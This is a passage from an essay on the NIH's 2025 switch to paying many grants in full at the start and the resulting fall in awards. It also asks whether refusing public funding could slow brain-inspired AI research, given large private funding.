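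The main cause was that NIH, which used to fund grants one year at a time, began in 2025 to pay for many of them in full at the start. Suppose a funder has $2.5 million a year and supports five grants, each lasting five years and costing $500,000 a year. If four are already running, they need $2 million, which leaves $500,000 for the first year of a new one. Paying for all five years of the new grant at once would take $2.5 million, which is $2 million more than the funder has left. In 2025 and 2026, NINDS spent about 38 per cent of its money for new and renewed research grants on grants paid in full at the start, up from 9 per cent in the two years before.

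This means the fall in grants overstates the fall in research. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH as a whole made fewer awards in 2025 than its average for 2022 to 2024 but spent more on them. The money is paying for research that will continue for years, and new awards should partly recover once fewer old grants need yearly payments. But a laboratory that closes in the meantime may not reopen. Joshua Jacobs, a biomedical engineer at Columbia University, told The Transmitter that his proposal had a score of 7 per cent, which he was sure NIH would have funded in earlier years, and that he didn't know whether to shut down existing projects. The shortage has continued, and by the end of July 2026 NIH had made about 10,000 fewer awards than at the same point in 2024, according to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools.

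Nobody can yet see how much this has harmed patients. In *The NIH funding crisis that could reshape biotech for years to come*, Foster warns of lasting consequences for drug discovery. If Azoulay's estimate of a lag of about 15 years is right, those consequences will start to show around 2040. Even then, the fall will be poor evidence about the effects of a cut aimed at research on learning algorithms, because NIH did not choose the lost projects by subject. They presumably included both Alzheimer's research and studies of how healthy mice learn.

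Private funders could replace much of what a public funder withheld. Flourish's $500 million is about 36 times the BRAID awards. Astera has committed more than $1 billion to brain-inspired AGI, over twice what the BRAIN Initiative will spend this year, though Astera will spend it over a longer period. Zador and colleagues say the whole industry invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI.

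They also give the best reason to think that public money matters more than these sums suggest. They write that nearly all of the industry's investment goes into one kind of system, the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. They argue that the major new designs in AI all began in academic research and that most drew on neuroscience, while companies made them larger. If the next design also comes from a university, a public funder might delay it by refusing a fairly small grant. But they are asking for money for this kind of research, and they give neuroscience generous credit in their history. Researchers at Google developed the transformer while trying to improve machine translation.

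Nielsen makes a different case for partial controls. He compares them to door locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that opposition to nuclear power delayed some kinds of reactor by making them more expensive to develop, without an outright ban. A funder who refused to pay for research on credit assignment would not raise its cost in the same way. The laboratories would need new funders, and the most likely ones want to build brain-inspired AI.
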